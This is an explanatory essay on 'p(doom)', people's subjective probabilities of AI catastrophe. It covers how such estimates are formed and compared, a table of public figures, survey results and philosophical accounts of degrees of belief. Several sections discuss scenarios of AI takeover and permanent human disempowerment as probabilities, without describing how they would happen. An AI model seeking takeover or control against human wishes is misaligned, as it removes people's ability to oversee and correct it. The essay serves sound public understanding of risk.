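# Comparing People's Probabilities of AI Doom, and What a High Estimate Tells You

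## What people mean when they give a probability of AI doom

People who build AI systems, study their safety or argue about them in public use the term P(doom) for their estimate, given as a percentage, of how likely AI is to cause an extreme catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a short Axios guide, that some people mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The nearest technical term is existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

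Published p(doom) estimates range from zero to above 99 percent. Nobody arrived at any of them by counting or measuring.

### Degrees of belief

A person's probability of AI doom is a credence, also called a subjective probability. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who gives 20 percent is about as confident of catastrophe as they would be of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn that holds 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

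Many familiar probabilities come from counts or known mechanisms. The yearly risk of a shark attack is the number of attacks divided by the number of people. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette has a one in six chance of firing because one of the revolver's six chambers is loaded. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and could hardly happen twice. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, ranks well-known people's p(doom) on a single ladder with Russian roulette, the yearly risk of a shark attack and a year of weekly BASE jumps (parachute jumps from cliffs and buildings). The ladder shows how large 15 or 20 percent is, but it also presents opinions and counted risks as if they were obtained in the same way.

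A p(doom) also doesn't come from a tested model. A weather service that announces a 70 percent chance of rain has run a physical simulation, and it can check how often it rained on past days when the simulation gave 70 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely heavily on this contrast in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), a republication of their 2024 essay. They argue that almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see rests on a validated method, while estimates of AI doom do not. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on the number before asking for the evidence.

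People who take the risk seriously mostly accept the factual part of this. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter for an AI safety textbook, write that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom), and that each estimate reflects one person's judgement of how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how well institutions will respond. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026, as quoted by Scribner, that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers are too unreliable for policy, while Grey and Segerie think that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities. The lack of a model does not seem enough to settle that disagreement, since people also decide whether to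 trust a business partner without a validated method, and some of them judge well. But it does mean that someone who says 73 percent has not necessarily done more work than someone who says "probably".

### Coherence and odds

Probability theory does not tell anyone how strongly to believe in doom. It restricts how a person's beliefs may fit together, and a set of credences that respects the restrictions is called coherent. The rules are short:

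- Every credence lies between 0 and 1, and a statement that cannot be false gets 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B), where "A given B" means the probability of A on the assumption that B happens. This is a conditional probability.

By the addition rule, a person who gives doom a 30 percent probability must give its absence 70 percent. The rule also implies that an event can't be less probable than a narrower event it includes. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so nobody can coherently give extinction 15 percent and existential catastrophe 10 percent.

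People often use the multiplication rule to build an estimate. In July 2023, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a figure of about 20 percent. His inputs included a 50 percent probability that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a probability of more than 50 percent that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second probability is conditional on AI reaching human-level abilities, the product is a little over 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. His other inputs presumably account for the difference between this and his 20 percent.

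The usual argument for obeying the rules is about bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 60 percent in doom and also 60 percent in no doom. By their own lights, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if doom comes, and 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. They buy both, spend $1.20, and collect exactly one dollar however the future turns out. (In the doom case there may be nobody left to collect it. That is a serious obstacle to real bets on the subject, though it does not touch the arithmetic.)

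Coherence is a weak requirement, however. One person can put the probability of doom at 1 percent and another at 99 percent, and both can be coherent, because the rules only require each person's own probabilities to be consistent with one another.

People can also express a credence as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. An 80 percent credence in catastrophe gives odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, or "4 to 1". Dividing 4 by 4 + 1 converts the odds back to 80 percent. Odds and percentages carry the same information, but odds make it easier to work out the effect of new evidence, because new evidence multiplies the odds.

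### From a forum comment to the headlines

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in risks from AI. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated the chance of the world ending from any cause, not just AI, and suspected it was because predictions of doom sell. For more than a decade the term remained jargon among the forum's members and some AI researchers.

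Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, may have unintentionally helped popularize p(doom). In April 2022 he published a bleak post known as "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's prospects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a collected forum exchange, another member calls the later fashion for p(doom) a predictable outgrowth of that post. Yudkowsky replies that he had written about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. He dislikes the practice of giving a p(doom) and says the figure serves socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

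The term reached the general public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and Hinton and Bengio began to issue warnings. By July, executives and safety researchers had spent months offering predictions under that name, according to the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*. His essay, which Scientific American reprinted as *AI Is an Existential Threat*, places the peak of worry in May 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed it.

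The term "P(doom)" returned to the headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. By October, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) plausibly suggests that the estimate shocked people because outsiders hear 10 percent as a safety warning and think of an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, whereas people inside a lab can use it to express enormous uncertainty about something without precedent.

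### The range of public estimates

The table shows ten estimates next to the corresponding entries, where they exist, in Grey and Segerie's list of expert views. Most of the quotations come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The figures for Ord and Yudkowsky come from AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts.

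| Speaker | Year | Estimate as the speaker gave it, or the nearest record | Entry in Grey and Segerie's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist, founder of AMI Labs | 2024 | less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | under 0.01% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | 10%, by 2120 | none |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | "around, like, 20 percent" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | 10–25% |
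| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | none |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | 2022 | little sympathy for anyone under 10% or over 90% | 50% |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 2023 | 20% that most humans die; 46% that humanity irreversibly spoils its future | 46% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project | 2023 | 70% (by 2025, 70–80%) | none |
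| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | 2023 | over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier | over 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2022 | close to certain that AI ends up "killing literally everyone" | over 95% |

People who aren't famous also give high estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people from two academic AI conferences, in which 48 percent put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean probability of a catastrophe within 100 years was 14.4 percent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean above the median, which was 5 percent.

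The fourth column leaves out much of what is in the third. Karnofsky ruled out only the two extremes, and the list gives the midpoint. Christiano answered two questions, and the list includes only one of his answers. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid strike, so somebody else must have supplied the percentage, which depends on the size of the asteroid and the length of time in question. More recently, as Scribner reports, he has called any guess a wild one and said that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", again without giving a number. In 2023 Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's range of more than 10 and less than 90 percent, which any single number would misrepresent. Hinton is usually listed at 10 to 20 percent, though he has also put his own view at more than 50. News reports can also change a deadline. The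 summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* moves Hubinger's catastrophe from "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts several years off the time he allowed.

Careless copying does the most damage near the top of the scale, where a small difference in percentage can be a large difference in odds. A credence of 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1. Hinton has attributed 99.999 percent to Yudkowsky, which is odds of 99,999 to 1, more than five thousand times as high. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* rejects the attribution and calls that degree of confidence insane. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who does give figures of this kind, appears at 99.9 percent in Grey and Segerie's list and at 99.99 percent in Scribner's article, and the odds differ by a factor of about ten.

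The estimates also differ in age, and an old number may not reflect a person's current opinion. Hendrycks moved from about 20 percent to over 80 in two years. Legg gave his answer in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Ord's figure is from 2020. Christiano's 46 percent dates from April 2023. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote, according to Axios, that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, without more robust alignment. That statement is conditional and gives no percentage, so it doesn't clearly replace his old figure.

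Even someone who corrects for all this and keeps only recent figures in the speakers' own words will find the figures hard to compare. Kokotajlo's 70 percent is almost three times Amodei's 25. He may believe the same thing almost three times as strongly, or the two men may be answering different questions and using the scale differently. A listener with no settled view who hears an informed person say 80 percent without hesitation also has to judge whether the estimate is evidence about AI or mainly about the person giving it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* questions whether the numbers are close to reality but still tells readers to treat them as reports of an emergency, while Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers that the figures have no authority of their own.

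## Which event, by when, and on what conditions

Kokotajlo's 70 percent and Amodei's 25 percent conflict only if both numbers concern the same proposition, one specific enough to be true or false, such as "AI systems will kill every human by the end of 2100." "AI will bring doom" is too vague, so anyone who gives it a probability has to decide, at least privately, what happens, by when, through whose actions and on what assumptions. People who decide these differently can give different numbers without disagreeing, or give the same number despite disagreeing a great deal.

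### Outcome, deadline, condition and cause

People use "doom" to mean different outcomes, some of which overlap. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, might kill everyone or leave billions alive. An engineered pandemic could cause extinction without a takeover. The death of 10 percent of humanity, a common threshold in surveys, would be a larger catastrophe than any in living memory, but humanity might recover from it.

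The term "existential catastrophe" can also cause confusion, because humanity could permanently lose most of its potential and still be fairly comfortable. The term arguably covers a world where people live long and pleasant lives while AI systems keep control of everything beyond the solar system. A comment on Isaac King's LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) illustrates the problem with an invented dialogue. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90 percent, by which she means permanent disempowerment. She doesn't particularly expect AI to kill anyone. Bob says 5 percent because he takes doom to mean that AI kills everyone, but he thinks disempowerment is 95 percent likely and accepts it in exchange for having AI. Alice concludes that he sees almost no danger of disempowerment. Their stated estimates differ by 85 points, but their estimates of disempowerment differ by only 5, and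 Bob's is higher. They never discuss their actual disagreement, which is about whether losing control would be acceptable.

The choice of event can also change how far apart two groups appear. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave a 20 percent probability to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower. The organisers also asked for the probability that more than 60 percent of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The medians for that event were 32 percent and 1 percent, which is a smaller gap but still a factor of 32.

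Deadlines matter because a later one can only raise a coherent person's probability. King lists "within 5–10 years" and "within 80–200 years" among the things people mean by p(doom), and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for AI killing us at any time, ever. Take someone who believes in a steady risk of 1 percent a year. Their probability of catastrophe is about 10 percent over ten years, 55 percent over eighty and 87 percent over two hundred. (Few people think that the risk is steady. Many expect most of it to fall in the years just after AI overtakes humans, in which case the deadline matters mainly through whether it comes before or after that moment.)

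An estimate may also be conditional. "If people build superintelligence, it will take over" leaves open whether anyone will build it, so a person can be nearly sure of this statement and still think takeover unlikely. Other common conditions are that progress is fast, that developers use today's methods, or that nobody intervenes. People can easily drop these conditions when they repeat an estimate. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, forum members discuss asking for the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One member objects that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer could drastically overstate the actual risk. The same member expects listeners to keep mistaking the answer for a plain forecast.

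Of the choices that define an estimate, the cause of the doom is probably the one speakers state least often. If a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, some people would count the deaths as AI doom and others as terrorism. Bengio's 20 percent included cases where either AI systems or people using them turn the technology against humanity. King notes that many people use p(doom) even more broadly, to cover threats such as nuclear war and climate change as well.

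### Three honest answers from one set of beliefs

Suppose Anna and Ben agree about everything relevant. Each gives a 75 percent probability that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, an 80 percent probability that it takes over if built, and a 50 percent probability that a takeover kills everyone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they also agree that only superintelligence could take over or wipe out humanity, and that any takeover or extinction would happen by 2100.

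Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have exactly the same beliefs about AI, and an interviewer asks each of them for their p(doom). Anna takes the question to be how dangerous superintelligence would be, and says 80 percent. Ben takes it as a request for a forecast for the century, and says 60 percent. Clara reserves the word "doom" for extinction, and says 30 percent.

| Proposition | Calculation | Probability |
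|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence takes over, if someone builds it | given | 80% |
| AI takes over by 2100 | 0.75 × 0.8 | 60% |
| Superintelligence kills everyone, if someone builds it | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| AI kills everyone by 2100 | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 30% |

On a published list, Anna would look like the pessimist and Clara the moderate. No argument about AI could bring their numbers together, because they don't disagree about AI and are only giving probabilities for different propositions. A reader who knew both propositions could convert one number into the other, but only with the intermediate probabilities, which people rarely give with their p(doom).

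David says 60 percent, like Ben, but he means the probability of takeover *if* someone builds superintelligence. He thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone will build it by 2100, so his probability for Ben's proposition is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, half of Ben's.

People can give the same event the same probability and still disagree about how it would come about. Eva and Ben both put the probability of takeover by 2100 at 60 percent. Eva is certain that someone will build superintelligence, and puts the probability of takeover after that at 60 percent, where Ben puts it at 80. They would therefore assess a proposed ban on superintelligence differently. Ben thinks a ban that works would remove an 80 percent danger, but that the technology might never be built even without one. Eva expects it to be built if it isn't banned, and thinks it is somewhat less dangerous than Ben does.

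The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out this kind of decomposition formally. They use four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans;
- p₂, that such AI takes over the key decisions;
- p₃, that its goals then conflict with human flourishing;
- p₄, that an AI whose goals were good at first cannot correct them when circumstances change.

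Doom can come by way of bad goals from the start, or good goals that later go wrong, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the formula gives 0.125 + 0.0625, about 19 percent. Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive, but puts p₂ and p₃ at 30 percent and p₄ at 50, gets 20 percent. Someone equally sure of its arrival who puts takeover at 80 percent, and both ways of going wrong at only 10, gets 15. Three similar totals, then. But multiplying p₁ by p₂ shows that these people give probabilities of 25, 30 and 80 percent to AI taking over the key decisions at all. (Growiec and Prettner count a handover to well-meaning AI as a takeover, which is wider than the usual sense.)

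They match these profiles to the published figures of Bengio, Amodei and Elon Musk, but warn that the inputs are their own illustrations and should not be attributed to the three men. The match with Bengio is also doubtful because the model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and his estimate allowed for misuse.

### Paul Christiano's separate figures

Christiano has done more than most people to keep the propositions apart. In April 2023 he published a short post, *My views on “doom”*, after people misread some numbers he had given on a podcast. He wrote that the question of a really bad outcome from AI has many versions with different answers, and he answered several of them. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that turns his answers into diagrams, reproduces the full breakdown:

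- **AI takeover: 22 percent.** Of this, 15 points are for AI systems that humans build, and 7 are for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20 percent.** Takeover accounts for 11 points. The other 9 are for deaths without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war or through terrorism.
- **Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46 percent.** This consists of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without one, and 15 for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy during a period of very fast change.

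"Powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete, and "most" means more than half. The three headline figures overlap, so they can't be added together. AI takeover accounts for less than half of the 46 percent, which may surprise readers who know Christiano only from lists of people who fear it. Only 11 percentage points of the takeover probability involve most humans dying within the ten years, so he seems to have expected most humans to survive in about half of the takeovers he had in mind.

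The deadline is also unusual because the ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, rather than on a fixed date. To compare the 20 percent with another person's estimate for 2100, a reader would also need Christiano's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Christiano stated no deadline for the 22 percent, but he explained in the discussion below the post that nearly all of it falls within the same ten years.

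His categories do not cover every future. One reader of the diagrams gives the example of a dictatorship that AI keeps stable for a thousand years before it ends. That future would be neither good nor irreversible.

Other people's summaries leave out most of this. A month before the post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed Christiano at 10–20 percent, in a column with other people's estimates of different things, though it did mark Karnofsky's 50 percent as the answer to "a somewhat related question". Grey and Segerie put Christiano at 46 percent, and Growiec and Prettner put him at about 50. The last figure is the most misleading, because Growiec and Prettner explain in a footnote that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century. Christiano's closest figure for that is his 20 percent for most humans dying, which includes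 outcomes short of extinction. A reader who saw these three figures might think he had grown steadily more alarmed, but the differences could come entirely from which of his answers each writer copied.

### One event under slow and rapid progress

A survey can avoid much of this by specifying the proposition before anyone answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the panel's ninth survey, which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top accuracy records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments) answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026.

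The catastrophe in question is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, counting only people who were already alive when the five years began. The panel estimated its probability by three dates and under different assumptions about how far AI gets by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers for a catastrophe related to AI were:

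| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For the same outcome, the deadline and the condition together change the estimate by a factor of 125. The Institute reports a roughly fivefold increase from slow to rapid progress, which holds for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Each of the six numbers assumes a scenario, so none is the median expert's overall forecast. For example, a forecaster might match the medians for 2100 and give rapid progress a 25 percent chance. If the slow figure held in all other cases, their overall probability would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 percent. It is hard to get the panel's own probabilities for the scenarios. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.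 As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* points out, that looks like a forecast of how a vote will split, and someone can be 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow". It would therefore be a mistake to use those percentages as the scenarios' probabilities in this calculation.

Even this survey leaves the cause a little open. The Institute introduces the event as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" but reports the answers as being about an "AI-related" one, which sounds wider. Some panelists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated dangers unrelated to AI as substantial. The median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. The median share of the risk that experts assigned to AI was about two-thirds under rapid progress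 and roughly 30 percent under slow progress. Opinions also varied widely around the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The choice of outcome matters more than anything else in the survey. The same experts gave a 62 percent probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Depending on the outcome chosen, a headline writer could honestly report that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

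Because the event is this well defined, some outside estimates can be compared with those in the table. Hubinger gives more than 10 percent to human extinction within a decade. He must therefore give at least as much to the wider event of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050, to which the median expert gives 5 percent even assuming rapid progress. So Hubinger is at least twice as pessimistic as the median expert, and probably far more, even though his figure looks much like the 10 percent in the bottom right of the table.

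### Whether to drop the term

King thinks this kind of confusion is reason enough to stop using "p(doom)" altogether. He argues that each meaning has its own point of dispute. Disagreement about the next ten years may really be about whether large language models can ever reach human-level general intelligence. Disagreement about what happens after such AI arrives may be about whether it quickly becomes superintelligent, and disagreement about superintelligence itself may be about whether anyone can give it the right goals. The single term hides which of these arguments people are having, so they talk past each other.

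King also argues that explicit probabilities make it harder to persuade people. Most people find them odd, and find the claim that AI might kill everyone odd too, so he expects an audience that hears both at once to reject both. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change convinced much of the public without leading with probabilities. He advises giving listeners who understand probability an exact description of the event, and telling everyone else in ordinary words that it is risky. Separately, he objects to the term as a badge of group membership.

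People can define the term when they ask or answer. It takes a few seconds to say, "My p(doom), meaning that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, is 20 percent." Using ordinary words instead of numbers is no clearer. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer, observes that "I'm optimistic" may mean a probability below 1 percent to one person and below 20 percent to another, and that without numbers neither would notice the difference.

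The reply seems right about conversations, where somebody can ask a follow-up question. It works less well for lists, headlines and tables, where most of the public sees these figures and where the definition is dropped first, as Christiano's was. "40 percent" sounds more complete than a vague phrase, so a listener may not suspect that anything is missing. King's criticism is also stronger for some comparisons than for others. Anna, Ben and Clara's figures ranged from 30 to 80 percent only because their definitions differed, so a gap between 60 and 80 may easily reflect no disagreement. But the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues remained after the organisers had defined the event for both groups.

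### Estimates that include the response to them

The hardest condition to state is what people will do about the risk, because the probability of doom depends on their actions, and their actions depend partly on how probable they think doom is. Suppose the risk is 90 percent if governments do nothing effective and 10 percent if they act well, and the chance of effective action equals whatever probability of doom experts announce. If experts announce 80 percent, governments will probably act, and the risk falls to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 percent. If they announce 20 percent, governments will probably do nothing effective, and the risk is 74 percent. The announcement matches the resulting risk only if it is 50 percent.

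Real warnings are far less effective, and one person's estimate hardly influences a government. But forecasters still have to decide whether to count the reactions they expect from other people, and the LEAP panelists differed on this. Some doubted that a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10 percent of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A low estimate from one of these panelists is partly a prediction that other people will be alarmed, so it would be a bad misreading to quote it as a reason for governments to relax.

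When an estimate already includes people's response to the risk, a listener also can't tell how much that response matters. *What is "p(doom)"?* reports a complaint by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen that people in the AI industry treat p(doom) as though it were fixed whatever they do. Giving two estimates, one with a response and one without, avoids this. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a survey in which experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in both cases. If nobody acts to reduce risk over the next five years, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to 5. The bar for catastrophe is far lower than in most uses of "doom", but the comparison shows how much the experts think action could achieve.

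The assumption that nobody acts is hard to define, however. When a commenter suggested separating the risk without intervention from the chance of a good intervention, Christiano said he might put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15 percent overall. If people never tried, he thought eventual takeover might be 80 or 90 percent likely. But he doubted that "no effort" describes a fully coherent possibility. Companies want products that obey their users, so they would do some of the work anyway, and it is hard to say where ordinary engineering stops and an effort to prevent takeover begins.

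Yudkowsky also wants the probability of doom to be conditional on actions. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* he proposes that people instead ask one another what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. We would probably learn more from the answers about how someone thinks the danger works than we would from a percentage. Other forum members quickly pointed out that his question is underspecified too. They asked whose policy he meant, since it could be a treaty, a national regulation or a decision by the heads of a few laboratories. They also asked how much remaining risk would count as prevention, since no policy brings the probability to zero and a 10 percent chance of extinction is very different from a 1 percent chance.

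## Whether the same percentage expresses the same degree of belief

Suppose Farah and George agree on exactly what it would mean for AI systems to take over by the end of 2100, and both give it a 70 percent chance. They may still not believe it equally strongly, and we can't compare their confidence directly to find out. George may say "70 percent" whenever something seems fairly likely to him, while Farah may say it only about things she would be surprised not to see happen. To decide whether their degrees of belief are the same, we need an account of what a degree of belief is, apart from the number a person says.

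### Belief as willingness to bet

The best-known account defines a person's degree of belief, or credence, by how they would bet. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed it in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti soon developed his own version. In its simplest form, a person's credence in an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. If George would buy a ticket on rain tomorrow for anything under 70 cents and sell it for anything over, his credence in rain is 0.7. Farah has the same credence if her price is also 70 cents.

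Money is a poor unit for this, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey therefore measured stakes in utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Take a good outcome Q, a worse outcome R, and a gamble that gives Q if the event happens and R if it doesn't. Then

credence = (u(gamble) − u(R)) ÷ (u(Q) − u(R)).

Suppose George values a weekend at home at 20 and a trip to Rome at 70. A ticket that sends him to Rome if it rains, and otherwise leaves him at home, is worth 55 to him. That is 35 points more than the weekend at home, and the trip to Rome is worth 50 points more, so his credence in rain is again 35/50, or 0.7.

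In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain consistency rules chooses as if they were maximising expected utility under one particular set of probabilities. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In principle, then, an observer could work out a person's credences from their choices, without asking for any percentages.

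The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to this whole approach in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He values Q and R equally, so the formula divides zero by zero, but he can surely think rain is more likely than snow. Edward Elliott replies in "What Is 'Real' in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence" (2022) that a credence is a state with a typical effect on choice, which would show up if the monk came to want something. This seems a fair answer to the example, but it makes credence depend on what people would choose if they had different desires, which nobody can observe.

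Caution causes a more practical problem because it can lead people with different beliefs to set the same betting prices. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, people weigh a chance p by a personal risk function r(p) before they act on it. If Farah's function is p², a credence of 0.7 makes her treat a gamble as though its chance were 0.49. George, who is neutral about risk, would value the gamble the same way with a credence of only 0.49.

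A bet can also change the probability of the event being bet on. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, by Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, distinguishes believing a statement from believing that it would be true if one bet on it. A smoker who bets heavily that she will quit has a new reason to quit, so the price she would pay for the bet overstates how likely she thought she was to quit without it.

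### Fixed ends and an unsettled middle

Economists have long struggled to compare utilities between people, because a utility scale has no natural zero and no natural unit. We could double all of George's numbers and add 10, so that home is 50, the ticket 120 and Rome 150, and the new numbers would describe the same preferences. So it is meaningless to say that Rome is worth more to George, at 70, than to Farah, at 60.

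Credence seems easier to compare because everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, but sharing those ends doesn't determine the numbers in between. If George ranks three statements in order of confidence, the numbers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 fit his ranking, and so do their squares, 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25. The addition rule for probabilities narrows the choice. If he finds two outcomes equally likely and is certain that exactly one will happen, each must get 0.5. With enough comparisons of this kind, only one number fits each belief.

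That fixes the middle of George's scale of confidence relative to its two ends. To compare George with other people, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson assumes that any two rational people are equally confident of whatever they fully believe, and equally confident of whatever they believe least. If so, the ends of their scales match, and a percentage that marks the same fraction of the distance between those ends expresses the same degree of belief for both people.

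Elliott objects that this assumes what it was supposed to explain. In his parody, a finite universe has a total mass of 1 and a total volume of 1, and the absence of any object counts as 0 on both scales. Masses and volumes both add up, so every object gets a number between 0 and 1 on each scale. If we assume that the universe has as much mass as it has volume, we can "prove" that a rock with 0.3 of the mass has more mass than a cloud with 0.2 of the volume has volume. This is nonsense, even though the two scales have the same endpoints and follow the same rules.

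His own solution returns to the betting formula, in which credence is one difference in utility divided by another, so the units cancel. George's rewritten numbers still give (120 − 50) ÷ (150 − 50) = 0.7. We can therefore compare George's credence with Farah's without knowing whether Rome means more to him than to her. On this view, two people's 70 percent expresses the same degree of belief if, leaving aside differences in caution, each values a gamble on the event at 70 percent of the way from the worse outcome to the better one.

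### Matching a belief against an urn

We can apply this without measuring anyone's utilities. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, some of them red, and Farah can choose between two tickets. One pays a prize if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays the same prize if she draws a red ball blindfolded. She prefers the rain ticket when 50 balls are red and the urn ticket when 90 are. If she has no preference when 70 are red, her credence in rain is 0.7.

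The method works because the prize is the same on both sides. If the prize has utility u and winning nothing has utility 0, the rain ticket is worth pu and the urn ticket is worth qu, where p is Farah's credence in rain and q is the share of red balls. These are equal only when p = q, however much she wants the prize. Buchak's kind of caution doesn't affect the comparison either, because Farah applies the same risk function to both chances. Her answer in balls would still be comparable with George's even if they differed in wealth and in attitude to risk.

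### Why prizes fail when the event is doom

Now suppose the event is human extinction by the end of 2100 and the prize is paid afterwards, so it is worth u if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. If p is Farah's credence in extinction, a ticket that pays out on survival is worth (1 − p)u to her. A ticket on the urn is worth q(1 − p)u, because she has to draw a red ball and also be alive to enjoy the prize. The urn ticket is therefore worth less whenever q is below 1.

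With 99 red balls in the urn, someone with a 10 percent credence in extinction values the survival ticket at 0.9u and the urn ticket at 0.891u. Someone with a 90 percent credence values them at 0.1u and 0.099u. Both take the survival ticket, as would anyone whose p is below 1. The rule that worked for rain would therefore imply that each is more than 99 percent sure humanity will survive. A ticket that pays out on extinction is worth nothing to anyone, so the urn ticket is worth more even with a single red ball in the urn.

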